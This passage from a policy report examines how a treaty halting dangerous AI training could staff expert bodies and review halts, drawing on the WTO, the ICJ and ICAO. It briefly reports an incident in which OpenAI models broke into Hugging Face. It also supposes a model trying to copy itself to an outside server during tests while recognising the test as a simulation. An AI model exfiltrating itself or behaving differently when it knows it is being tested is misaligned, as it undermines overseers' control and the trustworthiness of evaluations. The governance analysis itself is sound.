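The UN already has a panel of AI experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence but makes no decisions. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the panel, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel writes an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs when it thinks them necessary. Its mandate excludes military AI. A halt treaty could not copy that exclusion,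 because a government could then escape scrutiny by moving its training to the defence ministry.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises a brief by the panel on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The panel found that stopping this incident was no assurance that people could reliably keep AI agents under control. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety either. Both sides in a council could quote these findings. The brief came out about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident, by which time a dangerous training run might have finished. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned in July that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late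 to act.

According to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, more than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed them, and the Secretary-General recommended 40. No more than two could share a nationality, so the United States and China together can supply at most four members, although most frontier developers are in those countries. This limit makes the panel more representative, but it probably means fewer members have worked on the most advanced systems.

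The General Assembly appointed the whole list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Newsday reported that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour. The American representative called the panel an "overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The Inquirer quotes an American diplomat as saying that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The United States objected even though the panel has no authority over AI, so this administration would be very unlikely to let a similar panel order a halt.

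Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific bodies lose authority if they fail to balance independence with political legitimacy. A halt treaty could keep that balance by having a broad panel like the UN's choose a few specialists for each case. States would have some say over the panel but could not pick the specialists who judged a particular model.

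### The institutes as a jury

The network of AI safety institutes has more practical experience of testing than the UN panel, but its membership is narrower. Britain's AI Security Institute lists ten members (AISI, 2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network does not include China, India, Russia or any Latin American country. France is represented both directly and through the EU.

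If China joined and each institute had a vote, China would have one vote out of 11, and most of the others would belong to the United States and its allies. China could reasonably expect to lose any close decision about a Chinese model. The network was also not designed to make such decisions. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and describes its focus as the science of measurement and evaluation. The network could help a halt treaty most by agreeing on common tests, which Chinese laboratories could then repeat.

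### Who the experts work for

The institutes also belong to governments. A government that opposed a halt could cut its institute's budget, pressure the director or keep the results secret. Staff of the IAEA and the OPCW must not take instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The technical body's own staff should therefore make the formal findings, using the institutes' results as evidence.

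Candidates for the UN panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not bar employees of AI companies, though no more than two members can come from the same company. It does not specify what happens after a disclosure. Ukraine objected that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a large state-owned bank, but the Assembly appointed all 40 nominees, including him, in a single vote. A technical body that could stop a company's training would need a stricter rule that excludes experts from cases in which they have a stake.

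Ties to AI companies are especially hard to avoid because those companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models. Amodei's plan would use outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, to give a second opinion free of commercial incentives. Karpf replies that companies should not design their own oversight, however good their leaders' intentions. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, but bank supervisors have power only because governments require banks to admit them. Karpf compares evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

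Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year, and evaluators doing similar work for a fifth of that would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking. If the industry paid them as much as its own staff, they would depend on it for their income.

A treaty could solve part of this problem by giving evaluators a legal right of entry and paying them from public funds. Two hundred evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $80 million a year, which the leading AI states could easily afford. But companies offer their best engineers much more than that. The treaty could also bar evaluators from joining a developer for two years after they leave, though this would put off some good candidates.

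Experts can be biased by their public positions as well as by money. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN panel, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. A developer facing a halt could argue that he had already made up his mind, and campaigners for a halt could object to a scientist who had always dismissed the danger. Excluding everyone with a firm public opinion would remove many of the field's most experienced researchers. States could instead be allowed to reject a few experts in each case without giving a reason, as lawyers in some countries can reject jurors. The technical body would need enough specialists to replace them, but Karpf notes that AI safety is still a very small field.

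## Whether an independent panel could review a halt, as at the WTO

Even well-chosen experts can be wrong, and a state that has lost a vote on a halt will want someone else to check the finding. A treaty that allows this needs a review clause that says who may appeal, on what grounds, to whom and by when, and whether the halt applies during the appeal.

If only governments may appeal, a company has to persuade its own government, which may have voted for the halt. If companies may appeal directly, they can use the treaty against their own governments. A state that wanted a halt and lost the vote may also want to appeal. If the treaty allowed appeals only against halts, the panel could correct a needless halt but not a failure to halt dangerous training.

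The narrowest ground for appeal is that the body broke its own rules, for example by letting an expert with a stake in the case take part. A broader ground would let reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the finding and whether the halt covers more training than the danger requires. The broadest would have them repeat the evaluation and replace the body's judgement with their own.

The reviewers could be the council itself, a special panel or an existing court such as the International Court of Justice. They need a deadline, and the treaty has to specify what happens if they miss it.

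### Training while the appeal is pending

An appeal has suspensive effect if it suspends the halt until the reviewers rule. Suppose a review takes 30 days and the developer trains on 100,000 AI chips that rent for $2 an hour each. Without suspensive effect, the halt would cost the developer $144 million in chip rental, less whatever it earned by using the chips to run existing models. Delaying a valuable product could cost much more, so this example assumes a total of $1 billion.

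Suppose also that four halts in five are needless, which is a harsh view of the council. Enforcing every halt during its review then wastes an average of $800 million per halt. Suspending halts during review avoids that cost but lets a dangerous project continue in one case out of five. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, suspension is cheaper only if a dangerous project has less than a 1 in 2,500 chance of causing one during those 30 days. People who share Amodei's hopes for medicine would put the cost of a needless halt far higher, at least when it covers a whole class of training. If a needless halt cost $100 billion, the threshold would rise to 1 in 25.

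States could also use a common fund to compensate a developer for a needless halt, whereas nobody could undo a disaster that a halt would have prevented. But money would not restore a lost lead. A company six months ahead would lose about a sixth of its lead if inspectors stopped its training run for 30 days while its rivals kept training. A halt on a whole class of training would stop the rivals too, unless they cheated.

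Suspending a halt during an appeal would also encourage appeals made only to gain time. If a review took 90 days and a training run had 60 days left, the developer could finish the run before the ruling, however weak its case. A better compromise is to enforce the halt at once but let a reviewer lift it within two or three days if it was an obvious mistake, for instance if inspectors had tested the wrong model.

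### A council that judges its own disputes

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues leaves disputes to the council. Under Article XI, a state that suspects another of breaking the agreement notifies that state, the Director-General and the council. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the council to judge it. The council can hold closed technical sessions and ask the technical body for more documents. If it finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

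Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. They chose a faster timetable, hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before attacking a suspected project. But the draft sets deadlines only for the accused state, not for the council, and it provides no appeal to an outside body.

This procedure deals mainly with accusations between states, so it is poorly suited to a disputed pause. If the technical body paused a French training run by mistake, France would have no other state to accuse. France could ask the council for help, but the United States and China would decide whether to give it. The developer could not ask the council at all. The two powers need an appeal less, because each can veto the technical body's decisions.

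After any use of force, the council also reviews whether it was necessary and proportionate. Since council decisions need consensus, the United States would presumably have to agree before the council could find an American attack unjustified. Outside review would be most useful in a treaty with majority or reverse voting, where an outvoted state has no veto.

### How the WTO settles a dispute

The World Trade Organization has the most experience with binding review between governments. *Informing WTO Reform* (Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste, 2020) counts 623 disputes between pairs of members from 1995 to mid-2020.

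Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a government that objects to another's trade barrier must first ask for talks. If these fail within 60 days, or 20 in urgent cases such as those about perishable goods, it can request a panel. WTO members can refuse only by consensus, so the complaining state can block a refusal. A panel normally has three people, and citizens of the disputing states cannot serve unless both sides agree. If the sides have not agreed on panelists after 20 days, either can ask the Director-General to choose them.

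The panel establishes the facts and decides whether the trade barrier breaks WTO rules. Either side may then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court with seven seats, which reviews only the panel's legal reasoning. WTO members adopt the report unless all of them object, so the loser cannot block it alone.

The losing state has a reasonable period to comply. If it does not, the winner can ask permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. An arbitrator limits the retaliation to roughly the value of the trade concessions the winner lost. Hoekman and colleagues point out that members can in practice avoid an obligation by accepting retaliation. A government that expected a decisive lead in AI would gladly accept higher tariffs to get it, so a halt treaty could not rely on this penalty.

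The whole process is meant to take nine months from the creation of a panel to the adoption of its report, or twelve with an appeal, according to a WTO chart in WKO's *Ablauf des WTO-Streitbeilegungsverfahrens*. Early cases stayed close to the official deadlines, as the Cato Institute's *Trade Justice Delayed Trade Justice Denied* recounts, but later ones did not. *The Timing of Panel Reports* (2018) gives figures for panels that finished in 2017:

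| Dispute | Days from creation of the panel to its published report |
|---|---|
| Indonesia – Chicken | 684 |
| Indonesia – Iron or Steel Products | 690 |
| US – Coated Paper | 801 |
| US – Oil Pipes (Korea) | 965 |
| Brazil – Taxation | 987 |

The limit is nine months, or about 270 days, and even the fastest of these panels took two and a half times that long. Any appeal took additional time.

During a WTO case, the disputed trade barrier usually stays in place, and the loser owes nothing for the harm the barrier did in the meantime. The process therefore works much like an appeal with suspensive effect. If a halt treaty copied it, the disputed training would continue for two or three years while the case ran.

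### Appealing into the void

Before 1995, a losing state could block the adoption of a panel's report. The United States often won cases that the losers then blocked, so it pressed for strict deadlines and reports that no single state could stop. But the members still appointed Appellate Body judges by consensus. The United States began to refuse its consent, and judges were not replaced when their terms ended. One of its complaints was that the judges missed their deadlines, although Hoekman and colleagues found that panels overran theirs by more. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below three judges, the minimum to hear an appeal.

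States can still file appeals, however, and the members cannot adopt a panel's report until the appeal is over. A losing state can therefore "appeal into the void" and avoid the consequences indefinitely. An online encyclopedia article, *Appellate Body*, cites a WTO count of 32 rulings appealed this way by April 2025. According to the Third World Network, the United States did the same in early 2026 with a ruling that China had won in a renewable energy dispute. The law firm Freshfields explains that some governments have responded with laws that let them impose sanctions unilaterally in such cases.

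In 2020 the EU, China and other members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA* explains that the arrangement relies on Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, which already allowed arbitration. Its members promise to use arbitrators for appeals against one another for as long as the Appellate Body cannot hear them. The first case, described in IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from the EU. The second award came in mid-2025, according to the law firm Aceris Law.

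The MPIA, the WTO's interim appeal arrangement, binds only the members that join it, and the United States has not joined. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years. WTO ministers discussed reform in Cameroon in March 2026, but Lari-Williams, in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, describes dispute settlement as a "footnote" at that meeting.

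Under WTO rules, a single member can't veto a dispute report, but it can block the appointment of appeal judges. Russia and China used a similar gap when they blocked the experts monitoring sanctions on Iran. In a halt treaty, the consequences of disabling the review panel would depend on whether an appeal suspended the halt. If it did, a state could disable the panel, file an appeal that no one could decide, and train for as long as it liked. If the halt stayed in force during an appeal, the states that wanted it to last would have a reason to disable the panel.

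### How judges review science they cannot repeat

A panel reviewing a halt would have to rule on technical evidence it could not easily reproduce. WTO judges do this in food safety disputes, and they worked out their approach most fully in a case about beef.

In 1998 the WTO ruled against the EU's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The EU adopted a new version in 2003, based on new risk assessments, and argued that the United States and Canada should stop retaliating. A panel consulted six scientists. Where they disagreed, the panel sometimes followed the majority and sometimes the opinion it found most specific and best supported.

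The WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008) rejected this method. A panel should ask whether a risk assessment is "supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence", not whether it is correct. The panel identifies the science on which the government relied and checks that it comes from a qualified and respected source. It then checks that the reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the results sufficiently support the ban. The government may rely on a minority view if other scientists would recognise it as legitimate science.

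One of the six scientists, Dr Cogliano, showed why counting opinions would not have settled the matter. The EU claimed that no safe level of one hormone could be identified, while the United States and Canada claimed that a safe level existed and that the residues in meat were below it. Cogliano told the panel that the evidence proved neither claim. Each side had started from a different assumption about how the hormone damages genes.

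The Appellate Body also objected to two of the other scientists because they had helped write the international assessments that the EU was disputing. It reasoned that they would tend to defend their own work, so the panel had denied the EU a fair hearing by asking them to judge the EU's work. Under the same rule, a halt treaty could not let the people who designed a disputed test advise the reviewers.

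However, the appeal took 140 days, against a limit of 90, and did not settle whether the ban was legal. The Appellate Body threw out the panel's findings against the ban but considered the facts too contested to decide the question itself. It told the two sides to start new proceedings, more than ten years after the first ruling. Later panels have still used the Appellate Body's approach to scientific evidence as their starting point, according to IISD.

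### The same test applied to an AI evaluation

Suppose a technical body halts a developer's training because a model tried to copy itself to an outside server in four of 100 test runs. The developer appeals, arguing that the model had recognised the test as a simulation and was only playing a role in it.

The reviewers would read the logs and ask whether qualified researchers regard the test method as sound, even if most prefer another. They would then check whether the reasoning shows that the treaty's trigger was met. They would not rerun the test or vote on whether the model was dangerous. Four attempts in 100 runs are consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 10 per cent. That result supports the finding if the trigger is any attempt at all. If the trigger is a rate above 5 per cent, the technical body would need more runs to establish the finding.

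The developer's argument about simulation resembles the dispute over hormones. Since the evidence on models that recognise tests is mixed, the technical body could assume that this model had looked either safer or more dangerous than it was, as long as it gave its reasons and addressed the opposing evidence. But the finding would fail review if the logs showed that testers had told the model to copy itself and the report left this out.

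Finally, the reviewers would ask whether the result justified a halt that broad. A fault in one model might justify pausing that model without justifying a halt to every company's training.

At the WTO, this test favours the government that imposed the restriction. In a halt treaty it would favour the technical body, so most halts based on competent work would survive an appeal. Most refusals to halt would survive too, because a council that saw no danger could usually find respectable scientists who agreed. An appeal would therefore rarely change the result when experts disagreed in good faith. It would mainly catch bias, missing evidence and halts that were too broad.

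A panel that judged the danger for itself could do more harm than good. Suppose 90 of every 100 halts are justified, and such a panel is right 80 per cent of the time. It would lift eight of the ten needless halts but also 18 of the 90 justified ones. A panel that lifted halts only for serious flaws in the reasoning might lift four of the needless halts and two of the justified ones. If lifting a justified halt is worse than keeping a needless one, the second panel is clearly better.

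### A panel that could rule in three weeks

An international tribunal recently reviewed a science-based fishing ban in about six months. In March 2024 Britain banned fishing for sandeels, small fish that seabirds eat, in its part of the North Sea. The EU asked for a tribunal on 25 October 2024, and the tribunal ruled on 28 April 2025, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel* (2025). One of the three judges, David Unterhalter, had also presided over the beef appeal.

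The tribunal unanimously found that the ban rested on the best available scientific advice. It upheld the closure of Scottish waters but ruled that the UK had not properly considered whether closing English waters was proportionate. The government replied that the ruling did not oblige it to reopen those waters, though it would take steps to comply. So the tribunal could fault the decision without immediately ending the ban.

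The case took 185 days. The two sides spent 76 of them preparing their first written arguments, and the tribunal needed another 88 after the hearing to produce an interim report, take comments and issue its ruling. A halt panel could save much of this time if the technical body had to hand over its complete file on the day it ordered the halt, and if the panel skipped the interim report and wrote a few pages. The timetable might be:

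| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The halt takes effect, and the technical body hands its file to the panel and the affected state |
| 3 | Last day to appeal; three reviewers are drawn by lot from a standing list |
| 10 | Last day for written arguments |
| 12–13 | Closed hearing, with access to the model at a secure site |
| 21 | Ruling |

Reviewers would be drawn from a list of perhaps 15 people, some with experience of testing models and others of judging disputes. The draw would exclude citizens of the states directly involved and anyone who had worked on the evaluation. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped functioning after the United States blocked new appointments. To prevent this, reviewers would stay on the list until states agreed on their replacements, and their pay would come from a fund that no single state could block.

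The panel could uphold the halt, lift it, or return the finding to the technical body for two weeks of further tests while training stayed stopped. If the panel missed its deadline, the halt would continue for another month and then lapse unless the council renewed it. This would return the decision to the states, so nobody could make a halt permanent, or escape one permanently, just by paralysing the panel.

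Three weeks would still be too short for some disputes. If the two sides disagreed about how a model worked internally, experts might need months to investigate, and the panel would have to rule on whatever evidence it had.

### The case against any review

Opponents of review can point out that a council that can lift a halt can already correct its mistakes. If new tests showed that a model was safe, states could vote to let training resume without deciding whether the halt had been lawful. Repeating the test might take no longer than an appeal, and it would produce new evidence about the danger, while a panel would only re-examine the old evidence.

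An appeal could also make it easier to defy a halt. A government that kept training after a final decision would be openly breaking the treaty, but while an appeal was pending it could claim that the matter was undecided, even if the treaty kept the halt in force during the appeal. Each review would also reveal the details of a frontier model to more people, and the panel would compete with the technical body for the few experts who understand such models and have no stake in the case.

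The main political argument for review is that it would reassure states that fear a hostile majority. The WTO's history gives reason to doubt that it would reassure the United States for long. The American government helped design a system of compulsory review, used it for two decades and then disabled it. Since it would not accept foreign judges' rulings on tariffs, it is unlikely to accept rulings on its most valuable technology from three reviewers chosen by lot.

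But a council's power to correct itself is little use to a state that the majority wants to hold back. Members that voted for a needless halt to slow a rival would have no reason to lift it and could ignore a reassuring new test. An independent panel could at least show that the evidence did not support the halt, which would make it harder for the majority to punish the state for resuming. If the pause lasted only a week or two, a second test by a different institute would probably help the state more than an appeal. A three-week review would add little delay to a halt of several months, and the state would have much more to lose if nobody outside the council could check the finding.

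## Whether the International Court of Justice could hear an appeal

A treaty would not need its own review panel if states could take a disputed halt to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles legal disputes between states. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council elect its 15 judges in separate votes, and no state can veto a candidate. Judges stay on after their terms end until their successors take over. A single state therefore could not shut the court down by blocking appointments, which is how the United States shut down the WTO's Appellate Body.

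### How the court gets power over a case

The court can decide a case only if the states on both sides have consented. Article 36 of its statute, reproduced in IILJ's *Statute of the International Court of Justice* (2016), gives them three main ways to consent. They can make a special agreement to bring a particular dispute to the court. They can join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the court. Or each can make a standing declaration that accepts the court's power over legal disputes with any other state that has made one.

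A state can also consent, or refuse to, after another has sued it. France consented in April 2003, four months after the Republic of the Congo filed a case, according to an older ICJ handbook. In September 2025 Mali tried to sue Algeria for destroying a military drone. *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2025), from the NUS Centre for International Law, explains that the court will not act unless Algeria agrees.

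Neither the United States nor China has a standing declaration in force. The United States ended its declaration in 1985, after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it. China's government told the UN in 1972 that it did not recognise its predecessor's declaration, and it has never made its own. Russia has none either, which is why Australia and the Netherlands could not sue it directly at the court over flight MH17, as The Independent notes.

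A halt treaty would need its own clause letting states appeal to the court. States could not rely on a special agreement to bring a dispute there, because those that had just won a vote for a halt would have little reason to let the loser appeal. The treaty would also have to forbid members from opting out of the clause. The United States and China both belong to the Genocide Convention, but each joined with a reservation that keeps it from being sued at the court under that treaty without its consent. The clause should also be in the main text, because a state can leave a separate protocol without leaving the treaty. In 2005, after losing cases to Germany and Mexico, the United States left the protocol that gave the court power over consular disputes but stayed in the consular treaty.

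### Who could appeal, and against whom

Only states can be parties to a contested case, so an AI developer would need its government to appeal on its behalf.

An international organisation cannot be a party to a case before the Court. So if a technical body found a danger through its own tests and the council ordered a halt, the affected state could not sue the technical body or the council. The treaty would have to name an opponent, such as the states that had voted for the halt. Those states might have to defend test results that they had not produced and could not fully inspect.

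An advisory opinion, in which the court answers a legal question without two opposing parties, could avoid this difficulty. The General Assembly and the Security Council can ask for an opinion on any legal question. Other UN bodies and agencies can ask legal questions about their own work if the Assembly has authorised them. A single government cannot request an opinion, so a state that had lost a vote on a halt would need a majority in one of these bodies.

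In November 2023 the International Labour Organization asked the International Court of Justice whether a 1948 labour treaty protects the right to strike. Eighteen states and five organisations addressed the court, which answered in May 2026 that the treaty does, according to Raman, Win and Unnikrishnan (2026), in *UN Updates*. A body responsible for halting AI training could similarly ask whether "loss of control" covers a model that copies itself but still obeys instructions to stop. It could not ask whether the model was too dangerous, because the question has to be legal.

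Advisory opinions do not bind states, but states can agree beforehand to treat them as binding. A 1946 convention on the UN's legal immunities does this for disputes between the UN and its members. A halt treaty could do the same and require the council to request an opinion whenever an affected state wanted one. The General Assembly would first have to authorize the council to make such requests.

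### What the nuclear and chemical treaties allow

Existing arms control treaties give the court little power over findings like a halt determination. The IAEA's statute sends disputes about its meaning to the ICJ unless the parties agree on another method. But the agency's inspections rest on separate agreements with each state. The standard agreement sends most disputes to arbitration but exempts the finding most like a halt determination, which is the agency's Board finding that it cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use.

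Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states can take a dispute to the ICJ only by mutual consent, so either state can refuse. The governing bodies of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency can request advisory opinions from the court if the UN General Assembly authorises them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause on the court.

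### Appeals from the aviation council

Civil aviation provides a closer model. The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states and a 36-member council. Under Article 84, the council decides disputes about the convention that states cannot settle by negotiation. Council members that are parties to a dispute cannot vote on it. The losing side can appeal to the ICJ or to an arbitral tribunal, and must notify the council within 60 days of receiving the decision. Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, describes the convention as the only treaty in force that allows appeals of this kind to the court. The United States and China both belong to ICAO, so they already accept this kind of appeal for aviation and would be extending it to AI under a halt treaty.

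The clause was used after June 2017, when Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates broke off relations with Qatar and closed their airspace to its aircraft. Qatar complained to the council that October. The four states objected that the real dispute was about other agreements, which they accused Qatar of breaking, and that the council had no power to hear it. On 29 June 2018 the council rejected this objection by 23 votes to four, with six abstentions. Three of the four states sat on the council but could not vote.

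The states appealed within a week. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020) records that the judges unanimously rejected the appeal just over two years later. The same day, they rejected a parallel appeal by three of the states under a related treaty on air transit. These judgments settled only that the council could hear Qatar's complaints. The states made peace in January 2021 and reopened their airspace, and the council never ruled on whether the closure had been lawful.

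That two-year delay was possible because the court had decided in 1972 that states may appeal a preliminary ruling on the council's powers without waiting for the final decision. Iran made such an appeal in April 2025, in a dispute over the Ukrainian airliner that its forces shot down in 2020. A halt treaty could save time by allowing only one appeal, after the final finding.

In the Qatar judgment, the judges also asked whether the decision by the council of governments was correct, which is a stricter test than the one the WTO applies to scientific evidence. The judges could apply this stricter test because the limits of the council's power are a question of law. A decision that a model poses an unacceptable risk is much harder to call correct or incorrect. The council had not given reasons for its decision, and the judges said that reasons would help them review future ones. A halt council's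 decisions would also be harder to review if its members voted without giving reasons, so the treaty should require a written finding based on the technical body's report.

### Russia's appeal over flight MH17

The court is now considering its first appeal from a final decision of the aviation council, which found against Russia in May 2025 over flight MH17. Australia and the Netherlands brought the case in March 2022, nearly eight years after the attack, under the convention's rule against using weapons on civil aircraft. The council adopted its full decision on 30 June 2025, and Russia appealed on 18 September.

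Russia argues that it was not responsible for the attack, and that the council accepted weak evidence, followed unfair procedures and ordered remedies beyond its powers. Russia also relies on Article 89, under which the convention does not limit states' "freedom of action" in war. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention?*, argues that a state should not escape its obligations through a war it started. But he accepts that this principle would be hard to apply here, because no authoritative body has ruled that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014. An exception for military AI in a halt treaty would invite a similar argument.

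The judges will also have to decide how much to trust investigations in which one of the parties took part. The council relied on reports by the Dutch Safety Board and by an international team that included the Netherlands. In an AI case, China might object in the same way to a finding based on tests by the American institute. Foysal expects the judges to re-examine both the law and the facts but to defer somewhat to the council's assessment of the evidence. Otherwise, he argues, the first proceedings would mostly serve as preparation for the appeal.

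Russia's written argument was due on 29 June 2026, and Australia and the Netherlands have until 29 January 2027 to reply. Hearings will follow, a stage that a Russian official called "rather lengthy" in *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026), a June report by the state news agency РИА Новости. A ruling before 2028 would be quick by the court's standards.

### What stays in force during an appeal

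Under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, a council decision that an international airline is breaking the convention stays in force during an appeal unless the council chooses otherwise. An appeal on any other matter suspends the council's decision until the judges rule.

The MH17 finding is about a state's conduct, so Russia's appeal suspended it. In November 2026 Russia's foreign ministry described the decision as "frozen", according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). Russia therefore does not have to carry out the remedies while the appeal is pending, and it benefits from delay.

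A halt treaty should copy the Chicago Convention's rule for airlines, which keeps a decision in force during an appeal. The convention does not explain why its other decisions are suspended on appeal, but an unsafe airline can kill passengers before an appeal is decided, and the same reasoning applies to a dangerous training run. If an appeal suspended the halt, one made only to gain time could let training continue for two years or more.

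Russia's decision to appeal can support either side of the argument over court review. Its government had called the finding illegitimate and refused to recognise it, but it appealed instead of leaving ICAO. According to Pezzano, this was the first case Russia had brought at the ICJ. The right to appeal may have given an outvoted great power a reason to stay in the system. Or Russia may have appealed only to suspend the finding. A case in which a great power appealed while still having to comply would distinguish these explanations, but no such case is known.

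### Emergency orders

Under Article 41 of its statute, the court can issue emergency orders, called provisional measures, to protect the parties' rights until it reaches a judgment. It can issue these orders much faster than it can decide a case.

| Proceeding | Filed | Decided | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal: India v. Pakistan, overflights | August 1971 | August 1972 | 12 months |
| Appeal: Qatar airspace | July 2018 | July 2020 | 24 months |
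| Appeal: flight MH17 | September 2025 | Pending | Over 14 months so far |
| Advisory opinion: aid to Palestinians (urgent request) | December 2024 | October 2025 | 10 months |
| Advisory opinion: right to strike | November 2023 | May 2026 | 30 months |
| Emergency order: Germany v. United States (LaGrand) | 2 March 1999 | 3 March 1999 | 1 day |
| Emergency order: Ukraine v. Russia | 26 February 2022 | 16 March 2022 | 18 days |
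| Emergency order: South Africa v. Israel | 29 December 2023 | 26 January 2024 | 28 days |
| Emergency order: Nicaragua v. Germany (refused) | 1 March 2024 | 30 April 2024 | 60 days |

Either side in a dispute over a halt could use this power. A state whose developers had to stop could ask the judges to let training resume until they ruled. A state that had voted for a halt and lost could appeal and ask them to stop its rival's training in the meantime. Both could claim that waiting would do irreparable harm, the first because it would lose its lead and the second because a disaster could not be undone. The judges would have to choose between these claims within weeks, probably before hearing detailed evidence about the model.

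The state asking for an order must also show that it plausibly has the right it wants to protect. In September 2025 the judges refused, by 13 votes to two, to stop France from selling a confiscated building in Paris that Equatorial Guinea wanted back. Equatorial Guinea relied on an anti-corruption treaty that required France only to "give priority consideration" to returning property, so the judges saw no plausible right to the building. A promise to give "due consideration" to experts' warnings about AI would probably be too weak to support an order for the same reason. To make emergency orders available, the AI treaty would have to say plainly that training must stop when the trigger condition is met.

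An emergency order may also last for years. The court issued its first order in South Africa's case against Israel in January 2024, and South Africa Today's *ICJ Sets 2027 Deadline for South Africa's Reply in Landmark Genocide Case* reports that South Africa's next written argument is not due until November 2027. In AI, an order lasting that long would in practice decide the dispute.

States long disagreed about whether these orders were binding, until the judges ruled in 2001 that they are. The case concerned Walter LaGrand, a German citizen on death row in Arizona. Germany had gone to the court the day before his execution because the American authorities had not told him of his right to contact his consulate. The judges ordered the United States to do everything it could to delay the execution, but Arizona executed him the same day. In the 2001 judgment, they also ruled that the United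 States had broken the order.

Binding orders have not stopped great powers in more serious cases either. In March 2022 the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, and Russia continued the war.

### Where the veto returns

The court has no means of enforcing its judgments. Article 94 of the UN Charter lets a state that has won a case ask the Security Council to act against a loser that does not comply, but the permanent members can veto any such action, even when they are the losers. (The article mentions only judgments, so it is unclear whether it covers emergency orders.)

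The United States used its veto in this way after June 1986, when the court ruled that it had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The American government had already withdrawn from the proceedings. In July and October it vetoed draft resolutions calling for compliance, each supported by 11 of the Council's 15 members. The General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to three, with 47 abstentions, but it could not compel the United States to pay compensation. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, after a change of government.

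The court's inability to enforce its rulings would matter only if it upheld the halt, because a developer could restart its chips without help after a ruling in its favour. If the court ruled against the United States or China and training continued, the winners would have to ask the UN Security Council to enforce the ruling, and the losing country could veto that. A treaty with no veto in its own council could therefore still be subject to one if it relied on the Security Council for enforcement.

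The Chicago Convention partly avoids this by setting its own penalties. Members must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final ruling, and the ICAO Assembly must suspend the votes of a state in default. A halt treaty could require its members to stop selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to a state that ignored a final judgment. These sanctions would need no further vote, but they would hurt China more than the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

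### Would the court persuade states to join?

The court, like a review panel, might reassure states that fear a hostile majority. Supporters of this option can argue that established judges would do this better than a new panel. A state ordered to halt training could also appoint a judge for the case if no judge on the court had its nationality.

This reassurance would probably mean least to the United States and China, the two countries whose membership matters most. The United States has left proceedings, ended its declaration and withdrawn from a protocol after the court ruled against it. China refused to take part in the South China Sea case that the Philippines brought before a different tribunal, and rejected the 2016 ruling. Both countries accept the court's role in aviation, but no aviation case has required either to stop work on a technology it considers vital to its security.

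The court's speed is also a problem. It has a standing chamber of five judges for quick cases, and a halt treaty could commit its members in advance to using it. But the ICJ has never used the chamber to decide a case, so nobody knows how much time it would save. The court would be more useful for legal questions that can wait, such as whether the treaty covers AI training by militaries, while a faster panel checked the evidence for each halt.

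France, India and South Korea would probably gain more from such a clause than the great powers would. None of the three is likely to receive a veto under any of the proposed voting rules, and each might one day have a developer that the great powers wanted to stop.
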